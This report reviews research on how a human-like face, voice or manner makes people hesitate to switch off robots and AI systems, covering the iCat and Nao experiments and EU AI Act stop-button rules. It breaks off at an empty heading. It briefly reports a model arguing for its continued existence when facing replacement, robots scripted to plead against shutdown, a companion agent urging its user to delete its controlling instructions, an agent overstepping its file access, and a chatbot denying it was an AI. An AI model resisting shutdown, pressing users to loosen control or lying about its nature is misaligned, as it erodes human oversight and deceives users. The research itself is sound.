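# How a human-like face, voice or manner affects people's decisions to shut down an AI system

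## What human-like presentation is, and what a shutdown decision involves

Many robots and AI systems look, sound or behave somewhat like people. A few have a face or a body, but far more have only a name and a conversational writing style. Since at least 2007, researchers have run experiments on whether such features make people slower or less willing to switch a machine off. The question began with robots and now extends to chatbots, which have no power button within a user's reach, and to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This report covers people's decisions to shut a system down. Whether the system then stops is a separate, technical matter.

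### Anthropomorphism and human-like presentation

The psychology paper *On seeing human* (2007) describes anthropomorphism as people's tendency to attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents, based on what those agents do or what people imagine they do. People also anthropomorphise things that weren't designed to invite it, as when a driver pleads with a car on a cold morning. Human-like presentation is the set of design features in an AI system that invite anthropomorphism. A cue is any one of those features.

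Some papers use "anthropomorphism" for both the design of human-like features and people's attribution of human traits to things. *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* first defines it as imputing human traits to things, and in the next sentence uses "robot anthropomorphism" for the deliberate design of robots with humanoid features. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) combine both meanings in one definition, in which designers embed cues and users project their response to those cues back onto the system. The review *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* argues for separating the two, so that researchers can state precisely what they designed and what they measured.

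An experimenter can give a robot a face but can't ensure that participants will anthropomorphise it, or treat it as someone. If the face makes no difference to whether they switch the robot off, they may never have anthropomorphised it, or they may have done so and switched it off anyway. To distinguish these cases, a study must measure both anthropomorphism and the shutdown decision. Proposed explanations for why human-like cues would affect people include the media equation (people apply social rules to computers as they do to people) and accounts based on mind attribution (the belief that a system can think or feel).

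Six human-like cues recur in this research: a face, a body, a voice, a name, movement and emotional wording. The face can be just a drawing, like the animated avatar in Replika, a companion app (a chatbot service sold as a friend, partner or confidant). Nao, a small humanoid robot often used in laboratory experiments, has a body with a head, arms and legs. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have a voice but no face or body. The AI company Anthropic gave its models a human first name, Claude. Movement alone can make a machine seem human-like, as when an industrial robot arm leans towards a person's hands and seems to watch them. A companion chatbot uses emotional wording when it writes that it has missed the user.

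Each cue also varies in strength. On the visual scale, Xiao and colleagues put two dots for eyes at the weak end and a face modelled on a known individual at the strong end. They also include cues not listed above, which they call cognitive. These are outputs that look like deliberation, such as self-correction or an admission of doubt.

Designers can use names, avatars and human-like language to increase engagement, but these cues can also lead people to credit a system with more agency, benevolence and competence than it has, according to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026). Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Automatons* that until recently only people produced language, so a model trained on human writing can seem human even if its makers didn't intend it. A company could therefore remove a chatbot's name and avatar but still leave the strongest cue, its language.

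People can describe a machine as if it were alive after only a brief encounter, even if it doesn't look human. In *"It was Tragic"*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) seated 40 undergraduates in front of an industrial robot arm with no humanoid features. The students sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm appeared to follow what they did, and then each was asked to turn it off. All 40 described the arm's last movement in terms that fit a living thing.

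Technical knowledge does not reliably stop people from seeing an AI system's actions as its own choices. The participants in *A Life of Its Own* (2026) had configured their AI companions themselves. One of them had set up the routine that woke her agent at fixed times. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school, and after one wake-up the agent searched that school's website. She treated the routine as a mechanism but the choice of school as the agent's own. People who build themselves a companion are not a random sample, and their accounts cannot show how an engineer would react to a system in the workplace. The accounts do count against assuming that anyone who understands how a system works is immune.

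### Five acts that go by the name of shutdown

To shut a system down is to stop it, whether for a time or for good. The word covers acts with very different stakes.

| Act | Who decides | The loss | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a device | Whoever is at the switch | Its activity for the time being; memory and settings normally stay | Switch it on again |
| Erasing a system's memory | The user, or the company that runs the service | The record of past exchanges, and with it the system's apparent knowledge of the user | None, unless someone kept a copy |
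| Ending a chat | The user | Almost nothing if the user closes a window; possibly the whole history if the user deletes the account | Depends on what the service keeps |
| Stopping a faulty agent | An operator | The unfinished task, and any service that relied on it | Restart after repair |
| Retiring a model | The company that owns it | Users' access to that model | The company must have kept the model and must choose to reopen access |

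An operator, in the fourth row, is someone with the authority and the means to stop a system. A companion app user can leave the app but cannot stop the model for anyone else.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, sort the endings of AI companions by who or what causes them. The user may delete the app, cancel a subscription or gradually stop using it. The company may close the service, wipe the conversation history or change the underlying model. Other endings are caused by neither, such as when a payment fails or a phone goes missing. They also count cases in which the system is still running, such as when a companion sounds different after an update and the user regards the old one as gone.

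A company can retire an AI model, or withdraw it from use, without destroying it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says it has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in line with their number. It promises to keep the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which ended general access to the model but left the promise to keep its weights in place.

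The person who feels the loss of an AI system is often not the person who decides to shut it down. A participant in a robot experiment does both, but a user who mourns a retired model, as many did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, does not make the decision. That grief is therefore weak evidence of how an operator would behave when deciding whether to shut a system down. It can still affect the decision indirectly, since a company may delay or reverse a retirement because its customers object.

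People's beliefs about whether a shutdown is permanent may also matter more than whether it actually is. Switching off a Nao robot only pauses it, but a participant who has just heard it plead that it is scared of never seeing light again may not think of the shutdown as temporary.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

"Reluctance to shut down" can refer to any of four things. The first is whether the person stopped the system or left it running. The second is hesitation time, the number of seconds between the instruction, offer or objection and switching the system off, though each study sets its own start and end points. The third is feelings such as guilt, stress or sadness, which usually come from questionnaires and interviews after the event. The fourth is attachment, an emotional bond that existed beforehand and shows as distress at losing the system.

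The first three of these four measures varied separately in a single experiment by Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. Eighty-five people each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot. The experimenters scripted the robot to joke and talk about itself with some participants and to keep to the task with the rest. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In 43 cases, the robot objected aloud to being shut down.

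The objection made people more likely to leave the robot on. Of the 43 who heard it, 13 did so, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. The style of the conversation had no detectable effect on this choice, but it did affect the timing. Among people who heard the objection and still switched the robot off, those who had had the businesslike conversation waited 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had had the friendly one. The researchers had not predicted that direction. The friendly conversation made people like the robot more, and those who liked it more were more stressed afterwards, but liking had no detectable effect on how long they waited.

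The longest pauses came after the colder conversation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that these participants were more puzzled than sorry, because a machine that had talked only about schedules and questions suddenly voiced a fear. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The waits in that group also varied widely (the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds), so a few very slow people may have raised the average substantially.

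Timing also fails to capture the hesitation of people who never press the button, and Horstmann and colleagues left them out of that analysis. If a cue persuades the most reluctant participants to leave the robot on, they drop out of the timing data, and the average for everyone else could even fall. The decision to leave the robot on is also ambiguous. Of the 14 people who did so, eight said they felt sorry for it, but three said they did it because they were free to choose, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

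The way a robot moves as it shuts down can affect how people feel about the shutdown, but not a decision they have already made. In the robot-arm study, half of the students saw the arm go limp when they pressed the switch, as such machines normally do, and half saw it fold slowly into itself first. Of the 20 who saw it go limp, 17 described the movement in negative terms, mostly related to death, compared with three of the 20 who saw it fold. Because the movement began only after the students pressed the switch, it could have influenced only a later shutdown decision, which the experiment did not include. The students who saw the slow fold also rated the arm as more lifelike (3.09 against 2.68 on a five-point scale) but described its end more mildly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that turning off a machine must feel worse the more alive it seems.

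A person can also be attached to an AI system and still decide to stop using it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married Reddit user who was deeply attached to a character in a role-play app but uninstalled the app after deciding that the character was taking up too much of their life. The user reported feeling empty and broken afterwards.

### Why the person's willingness matters

Shutdown is one of the most basic ways people can control a machine, and lawmakers have begun to rely on it. In the European Commission's July 2026 text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it may present a risk. Both duties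 begin to apply in December 2027.

A stop button solves the engineering problem, but a person still has to press it, perhaps quickly and perhaps while the system produces reasons not to. Systems can now produce such reasons without anyone scripting them. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output, but it has no corresponding clause on reluctance to stop a machine that seems like a person.

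The harm from a delayed shutdown depends on the system. Waiting ten extra seconds to switch off a toy-sized robot on a laboratory table does no harm, but an agent that is deleting files can do a lot of damage in that time. Whether people shut a system down and how long they hesitate affect safety more directly than how they feel, because a person who feels bad but acts promptly has still exercised control.

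### The student and the operator

Most of the experimental evidence comes from people who have never had to stop a system in a real situation. In the Horstmann experiment, 96.5% of the participants were students, and the average age of participants was just under 23. None had switched off a Nao robot before, and eleven needed the experimenter's help to do it. Oberlender and Erel's participants were all undergraduates who took part for course credit. Both teams used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous.

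Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The students in Horstmann and colleagues' study had no such mandate. When asked whether the words over the loudspeaker had been a request or a free choice, they gave answers that averaged almost exactly halfway between the two. Leaving the robot on broke no rule and harmed no one, so a little pity or curiosity could sway their decision, whereas an operator is accountable for leaving a faulty system running.

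That difference suggests that laboratory studies overstate how often a trained person would fail to act. Familiarity makes the comparison less certain. A student meets the machine once, while it is still new. An operator may have shut the same system down a hundred times and stopped noticing its voice, or may have worked beside it for a year, long enough to form an attachment that is unlikely to develop in ten minutes in a laboratory.

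## Why a face or voice could change the decision

Three theories help explain why an operator might treat a machine with a voice differently from one without. None was designed to explain shutdown, so any predictions about it are inferences from the theories. They also differ on whether an operator must believe something about the machine for its human-like cues to have an effect.

### Social habits applied to machines

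Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in their 1996 book *The Media Equation* that people follow the same social rules with computers and television as they do with one another. They reasoned that only living creatures behaved socially for most of human history, so a machine that praises a user triggers an evolved, automatic response before the user has considered what it is. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, described these responses as mindless and argued that anthropomorphism could not explain them. On this account, a user can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

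Early experiments suggested that people respond to computers in some of the ways they respond to other people. According to *Talking body*, people thought better of a computer when experimenters labelled it a teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. In a 1994 test of politeness, a desktop computer showed students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated its performance on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. People are similarly kinder about an interviewer's work when the interviewer asks them about it. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". The experiment was small, with ten students in each group.

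Applied to shutdown, the media equation predicts that an operator would find it harder to stop a system that asks "Shall I stop now?" than to stop the same system from a separate control panel. It also predicts that training would do little to prevent this, since Reeves and Nass wrote that "*all* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". But politeness alone would probably make the operator delay rather than refuse, since people end conversations every day without thinking it wrong.

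The main criticism is that the politeness result may no longer hold. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 participants. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name of the research programme that grew out of the media equation.) Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar attributes the original result to novelty, because in the early 1990s even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, and a machine that commented on their performance was a strange experience. However, participants in the replication who were familiar with cloud computing may have assumed that the second machine could pass their answers to the first, and so may have been polite to both. The replication also tested only politeness, one of several social responses that the theory covers.

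Researchers disagree about whether the media equation holds for newer systems. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will hold for chatbots because they are still an emerging technology and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. The first reason weakens as chatbots become familiar. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another proposal, that people who use such systems often enough develop separate habits for dealing with them, which replace the habits they learned with people. If so, an operator who has closed thousands of chat windows might stop an agent just as readily, however human it sounded.

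A rival explanation is that people are responding to an unseen human, such as the programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving all participants an identical interaction but telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The same method would suit shutdown research, because an operator who hesitates to stop a colleague's agent may be thinking of the colleague.

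### When people see something human

*On seeing human*, by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, sets out a three-factor theory that predicts when people will anthropomorphise. It gives one cause related to knowledge and two related to motivation.

The first cause is how readily a machine brings to mind what people know about humans. People understand themselves far better than they understand any machine, so they draw on that knowledge when a machine seems similar enough to them. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports Epley's view that eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of a human. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, gestures and a sense that the robot belongs to one's own group can do the same. A company that introduces an agent as a member of the team may therefore be adding a cue without changing the software.

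The theory's second cause of anthropomorphism is the need to understand and predict what is going on, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* summarises an experiment in which Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues gave people descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. People anthropomorphised the unpredictable gadgets more. Operators usually consider shutting down a system when it has started to behave oddly, which is also when, according to the theory, it should seem most human.

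The last cause is the need for company. A lonely person has more reason to find a companion in a machine, so under the theory, someone working alone on a night shift should respond more strongly than someone in a busy control room. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* treats anthropomorphizing voice assistants as a way for users to satisfy both motivations.

Unlike the media equation, this theory explains people's responses by the human qualities they attribute to the machine. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) say in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing an agent as human-like affects whether people think it deserves moral care, whether they hold it accountable and whether it can influence them. An operator who thinks an agent deserves care may hesitate to stop it, while one who holds it responsible for deleting a customer's files may stop it sooner.

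The theory's main weakness as a guide to shutdown is that it explains why people see something human in a machine but not what they will do about it. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Unpredictability encourages people to anthropomorphise a thing, but anthropomorphising it can also make it seem more predictable. An operator might decide that a malfunctioning agent "got confused", feel that its behaviour now makes sense, and worry less about what it will do next, even though nobody has found the fault.

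### Thinking and feeling

The word "mind" covers abilities that matter in different ways to someone deciding whether to shut down an AI system. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on capacities such as feeling pain and making plans. The answers varied along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, such as feeling hunger, fear or joy. Agency is the capacity to think and act, including planning, memory and self-control. People credited the robot with some agency but very little experience.

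Reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with its perceived experience, while the belief that it deserved punishment for wrongdoing correlated mainly with its perceived agency. So cues that suggest feeling should do the most to make a shutdown seem wrong. On this theory, people should feel less guilt about stopping an agent that lays out a careful plan for the next six hours, which suggests agency, than about stopping a robot that says it is afraid of the dark, which suggests experience.

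Agency could still make an operator more or less likely to shut a system down. One operator may think that a system which plans well is competent and can safely continue, while another may think it is more dangerous when it goes wrong.

Gray, Gray and Wegner only asked people to compare described characters, whereas an operator has to act on a system that is running and may be talking. People's conclusions about a robot in a questionnaire may differ from their reactions when one speaks to them. Some users say a chatbot feels nothing but still feel bad about insulting it, which a theory based on considered beliefs does not explain well.

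### Sympathy and trust

These theories suggest two ways a human-like presentation could lead an operator to leave a faulty system running. One is sympathy, where the operator feels that switching the system off would wrong it. The other is trust, where the operator thinks the system is less likely to do harm and so sees less need to switch it off, even if they don't care about the system itself.

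A simple rule makes the difference clearer. Suppose an operator shuts a system down when

p × L > C + M

Here p is the operator's estimate of the probability of harm, L is the loss if the harm happens, C is the loss from interrupting the system's work, and M is how wrong the operator feels it is to switch the system off. L, C and M are in the same units. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

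Let L = 100, C = 5 and p = 0.08. The expected loss from leaving the system on is 0.08 × 100 = 8. If the operator feels no moral cost (M = 0), the loss from stopping it is 5, so the operator shuts it down. If the system pleads and the operator then feels a moral cost of M = 4, the loss from stopping it rises to 5 + 4 = 9, so the operator leaves it on.

If M is again 0 but a calm, friendly voice halves the operator's estimate of the risk to p = 0.04, the expected loss is 4. This is less than the interruption cost of 5, so the operator again leaves the system on. An observer who recorded only whether the operator pressed the switch could not tell these two cases apart.

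Under this rule, the operator acts only when the probability of harm, p, exceeds (C + M) / L. With no human-like cue, that threshold is 5%. Sympathy of M = 4 raises it to 9%. An operator who feels no sympathy but halves every risk estimate acts only when the real probability is above 10%.

Sympathy and misplaced trust can have different effects in a larger system. Let L = 1,000 and C = 50, so that the threshold without any cue is still 5%. The same moral cost of 4 now raises it only to 5.4%. The operator who halves every estimate still waits until the real probability passes 10%, twice the threshold, and now risks a loss ten times as great. If M, the moral cost the operator feels, stays about constant as the stakes rise, sympathy matters most for systems that can be interrupted with little disruption. But M may rise too, because an operator would probably feel worse about erasing years of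 a companion's memory than about pausing it for an hour.

The rule treats shutdown as a yes-or-no choice, although operators can often restrict a system instead. It also has no term for politeness, which might delay an operator who has already decided to act, and it doesn't address whether an operator's moral reluctance to shut down a system is justified.

### How to tell the routes apart

The most direct way to tell trust from sympathy is to ask operators to estimate the risk before they decide. If a voice lowers the estimate, the voice is working through trust. If the estimate stays the same but fewer people shut the system down, sympathy is the better explanation. The order matters because a person who has spared a machine out of pity may justify the decision by saying that the machine was probably safe.

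An experimenter could also try to remove the influence of trust or sympathy and see whether the effect remains. Giving everyone the same credible estimate of the risk, such as a reading from an independent monitor, should remove most of the effect of trust. Telling people that the system's memory is saved and that it will restart unchanged should reduce sympathy, because the system would lose little by being shut down. If a human-like voice still made people less willing to shut the system down after both changes, that would suggest another cause, such as politeness or deference to whoever built the system.

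People's feelings afterwards can also help show whether sympathy or trust influenced their decision. Someone who shuts down a system despite feeling sympathy for it should report guilt. Someone who trusted the system and stopped it only after a warning is more likely to report surprise or doubt about the warning.

Hesitation time is much harder to interpret. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) told people to hit a humanoid robot called Pepper, stopped them once they stood up to do it and then asked what they had been thinking. The 65 interviews showed that some hesitation came from seeing the robot as social. People also hesitated because they worried about the robot's cost, needed time to take in the instruction or were responding to the experimenter's authority. The rule above would put worry about an expensive robot in C, but it has no place for time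 spent making sense of a bizarre request. The same problem affects any study that treats delay as a sign of how alive a robot seems, including a 2007 switching-off experiment by Bartneck and colleagues.

Many laboratory experiments cannot test whether a human-like face or voice affects the decision by increasing trust. The robot in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues posed no danger, so its voice could not have made it seem less dangerous. Evidence about trust has to come from settings where the machine could do harm.

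### Whether knowing that it is a machine removes the response

According to the media equation, a plain notice that a system is an AI would do little to reduce the effect of human-like cues, because people's response to the cues does not depend on mistaking the system for a person. Two recent interview studies offer some evidence on this, though neither asked anyone to shut a system down permanently.

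Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk to a companion chatbot called Day over about a month. The consent form described Day as an AI that mimicked human behaviour. Its hidden instructions were to present itself as a person, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI. The instructions also gave it one of two strategies, either to keep pressing for more depth on a subject or to act bored and change the topic. Most participants experienced both.

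Some participants felt guilty about how they had treated Day. One man who had been feeding it absurd claims stopped because "it felt like I was being mean to someone". A woman who thought she had hurt its feelings felt she had to make up for it. Both knew they were talking to an AI. But the guilt arose during the chats, before the researchers had explained how Day worked. It therefore shows only that a general awareness of talking to a machine did not prevent guilt.

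In the interviews that followed, the researchers showed participants the psychological profile that the system had written of them, its stored memories and its goals for their conversations. This changed how all 22 saw their earlier conversations. Eleven looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them, and three laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to influence it. But 16 still credited it with adapting to them, and participants kept saying that it had "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Yun and colleagues do not say how many talked this way.

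In a later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) conclude that "experience is not simply overwritten by knowledge". The guilt is better evidence for this than the language, because people say that a chess program wants the queen without believing that it wants anything, while the man who felt mean changed what he did. Even his case is uncertain, because the researchers had told participants to behave as if they were chatting in a coffee shop where others might overhear, so some of their politeness may have been meant for a human audience.

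Guilt and talk of intentions did not keep people in a conversation either. One participant said that he usually left when he was bored, and another broke off a session after ten messages because Day annoyed her. When the first participant tried to drop a subject, Day startled him by resisting: "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." A participant who had built up a warm rapport with Day in Italian took it harder when a technical reset, which was not her decision, wiped its memory and changed its gender. She felt as if she had lost her "bestie".

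The ten women interviewed for *A Life of Its Own* knew far more about their systems because they had built or modified them. Nine described their agents as romantic partners. One woman said that AI has no consciousness, but also that hers had come to feel more like a being with a soul.

She still cut the agent's permissions to read-only after it changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another participant let her agent do most things freely but required it to ask before spending money. These women limited their agents despite being attached to them. However, they had a milder option than shutdown, and the first woman set the read-only limit after the agent had done damage.

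Sometimes the relationship made users more willing to loosen control instead. One woman deleted much of her agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that governed its behaviour, after it complained that they were too controlling. She said she did this at its "strong suggestion", but she kept the right to step in when it made errors. Another had decided against giving her agent a camera, but said that a strong request from it might make her reconsider. No one had deceived either user about what the system was.

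One participant did stop using her companion for a time. It no longer interpreted its memories or expressed itself in the way she was used to, and she had tried to repair it without success. She was also busy with other things. Because the companion no longer resembled the personality she had known, her case is weak evidence about whether she could have set it aside before it changed.

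## Experiments in which people are asked to switch a robot off

Only a handful of experiments have let people actually switch a robot off. In most of them, participants spent a few minutes on a task with a small talking robot, which then objected to being switched off. In the earliest of these experiments, published in 2007, every participant switched the robot off anyway. In two later ones, about a third of the people who heard an objection left the robot on. An experiment with a robot arm instead examined how people interpret the movement a machine makes as it stops.

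### A robot that would lose its memory

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) is named after the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut shuts it down. The experiment used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat-like face and motors that move its eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. Each participant worked with it for eight minutes on Mastermind, a puzzle in which players look for a hidden combination of colours.

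The researchers varied how intelligent and how agreeable the robot was. Puzzle-solving software supplied good suggestions for the intelligent robot and poor ones for the unintelligent robot. The agreeable robot politely asked whether it could make a suggestion, while the disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, following a fixed protocol.

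Before the game, participants read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the game ended, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. The robot immediately began to plead, saying things such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The switch was a dial, placed so that the participant was between it and the robot. Turning the dial slowed the robot's speech, and turning it back sped the speech up again, so people could hear the effect and change their minds partway. Nobody urged them to continue, and they were free to leave the robot on.

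All 38 people in the analysis turned the dial to "off". The researchers excluded another 11 participants, seven because a software fault kept giving them the same puzzle and four because of irregularities in the procedure. People's responses to the four versions of the robot differed only in the time they took to turn the dial, measured from the instruction until it reached "off".

| Average hesitation time | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
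|---|---|---|
| Unintelligent robot | 11.8 seconds (11 people) | 17.7 seconds (11 people) |
| Intelligent robot | 15.3 seconds (8 people) | 34.5 seconds (8 people) |

The robot's intelligence and agreeableness both had statistically significant effects on how long people waited (p = 0.048 and p = 0.015). Other researchers usually cite the finding that people waited three times as long, which compares 34.5 seconds with 11.8 and is based on 19 people. Waits for the intelligent, agreeable robot varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 23.1 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups is wide, from about 3 to 42 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results "with great care" because the groups were small.

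The robot started talking as soon as the instruction ended, so people spent part of the measured time listening to it, and that part was not reluctance. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of the waiting happened before people began to turn it. Because every participant heard the robot plead, the experiment cannot show whether the pleading made any difference.

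Bartneck and colleagues used hesitation as a measure of how alive the robot seemed, and concluded that intelligent and agreeable robots seem more alive. But they did not ask participants how alive the robot seemed, so they had to assume that this was why people hesitated. They also discuss reciprocity, since people may feel they owe a favour to a robot that helped them win a game. They argue that this still implies the robot seems alive, because switching off a lifeless thing does it no harm. That inference is open to doubt, because under the media equation people can follow social rules with a machine without believing anything about its inner life.

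Participants liked playing with the unintelligent robot more (average ratings of 5.2 and 5.5, against 4.1 and 4.6 for the intelligent one) but switched it off sooner, so enjoyment does not explain why they waited longer to switch off the intelligent robot.

### A robot that participants could leave on

In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, each participant planned a week's activities with a Nao robot and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then announced over the loudspeaker that the computer needed some time to save the data, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With 43 participants, the robot responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark. With the others, about half of the participants, it stayed silent, which provided a comparison that the iCat study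 lacked.

Of those 43 people, 13 left the robot on (30.2%), compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent (2.4%). The difference is about 28 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance between samples of this size, is

√(0.302 × 0.698 / 43 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 42) ≈ 0.074

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42 percentage points for the objection's effect. This formula is not very reliable when one of the counts is as low as 1, but a method designed for small counts gives almost the same range, 13 to 43. The objection therefore very probably persuaded some people, but the share could be anywhere from about one in eight to two in five. Most of those who heard it, 30 of the 43, switched the robot off.

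The experiment found no detectable difference between the friendly and businesslike conversations (p = 0.24), but this is not strong evidence that style doesn't affect whether people switch the robot off. Only 14 people in total left it on, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Horstmann and colleagues also measured hesitation differently from the iCat study. They timed it from the end of the announcement or objection, which excluded listening time, to the participant's first attempt to press the button. People hesitated for 4.7 seconds on average when the robot stayed silent and 10.0 seconds when it objected.

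The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on the effect of a pleasant manner. People waited longer to switch off the agreeable iCat than the disagreeable one, but after an objection they switched off the friendly Nao sooner than the businesslike one. Differences in the scripts may explain this. The disagreeable iCat was pushy, whereas the businesslike Nao was impersonal but polite, with lines such as "Your answer has been recorded." Perhaps rudeness made people switch off the iCat sooner, and kindness did little to delay them.

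Pity may not have been the only reason participants left the robot on. Six of the 14 who left it on said they didn't want to act against its will, although some of the six may also have been among the eight who felt sorry for it. One 20-year-old wrote that Nao had said "he does not want to be switched off". If a stated wish is enough for some people, a system could make them reluctant to stop it just by expressing a preference, without showing fear or distress.

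### Whether an instruction makes the difference

Everyone in the iCat experiment switched the robot off, but almost a third of those who heard Nao object left it on. An obvious explanation is that Bartneck and colleagues told participants to switch the robot off, while Horstmann and colleagues only gave them the option. This is more plausible because the iCat's users faced erasing it permanently, which should have made them more reluctant than people who expected only to pause a robot. If the explanation is right, the Nao result is weak evidence of how an operator whose job includes shutting systems down would act.

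However, most of the people whose robot stayed silent evidently took the option of switching it off as a hint that they should, since 41 of the 42 did so although they gained nothing by it. All 38 participants in the iCat experiment also switched the robot off, but that result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 9%.

A third experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students in Hungary to turn a Nao robot off after finishing a task with it. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Despite the instruction, 35 of them (33%) left it on, about the same proportion as when Horstmann and colleagues let people choose whether to turn the robot off.

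| | Bartneck and colleagues | Horstmann and colleagues | Őrsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | iCat | Nao | Nao |
| Wording | Instruction, before the game and again after it | Offer, after the tasks | Instruction, before the task |
| Loss that participants expected | Permanent loss of memory and personality | None stated | None stated |
| Switch | Separate dial | Button on the robot | Button on the robot |
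| Experimenter | In another room | In another room | Behind a partition in the same room |
| Left on after an objection | 0 of 38 | 13 of 43 | 35 of 106 |

The timing of the instruction may matter. Bartneck and colleagues repeated theirs just before the robot pleaded, but the Hungarian students had heard theirs before the task began, so the robot's request was fresher in their minds than the instruction. The experimenter had also told them, as a pretext for staying in the room, that the robot should not be left alone under any circumstances. This could have made the robot seem to need looking after.

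The figure of 35 may also include students who were unsure rather than unwilling. Őrsi and colleagues stopped timing when a student pressed the button, said they didn't want to, or said they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured undecided students that switching the robot off was safe and would not harm it. If the researchers counted some of those students as having left the robot on, fewer than a third refused outright. The experiment also had no group whose robot stayed silent, so it is unclear how many students would have forgotten or ignored the instruction anyway.

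Other differences between the experiments could also explain the contrast. The two robots that people left on were both Naos, which have a humanoid body, while the iCat resembles a cat. Bartneck and other colleagues compared the iCat with a humanoid robot, Robovie II, in 2009, but they were studying how alive and how intelligent the robots seemed. Horstmann and colleagues cite related work by the same group for the view that a robot's behaviour affects how alive it seems more than its body does. The position of the switch could be another reason, since a participant who turns a dial does not have to touch the pleading robot. Sörengård (2024) studied the position of the button, among other things.

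Whether people are instructed to switch a robot off or offered the option may therefore affect their decision, but these experiments did not test this directly. To test it, researchers would need to use one robot with one objection, and randomly assign people to an instruction or an offer, and to a permanent erasure or a temporary pause. They would also need more participants than any of these experiments had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 30% to 15%, they would need about 120 people given an instruction and 120 given an offer, all of whom heard the robot object.

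Őrsi and colleagues ran a controlled test of a related question, whether it matters if the person is in charge of the robot. They randomly assigned students to three versions of a task in which the robot crossed a board of illustrated tiles or discussed an imaginary route. Some students supervised the robot and could forbid its moves. Others worked as its equals, and each could forbid the other's moves. The rest only talked with the robot, and neither controlled the other.

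The students' position had no detectable effect on whether they left the robot on (p = 0.78), but it did affect how long they took to decide. Supervisors who turned the robot off decided more quickly, and those who left it on took longer. Őrsi (2024) adds in his doctoral dissertation, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, that even the fastest group hesitated for 8 seconds on average.

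Of these experiments, this one comes closest to putting people in an operator's position. It suggests that authority over a machine makes people quicker to switch it off but no more likely to do so. But the evidence is thin. If the 35 students who left the robot on were spread evenly over the three versions, only about a dozen were supervisors. The supervisors' authority also lasted only for a board game, which is very different from being responsible for what a system does.

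### How press accounts changed the results

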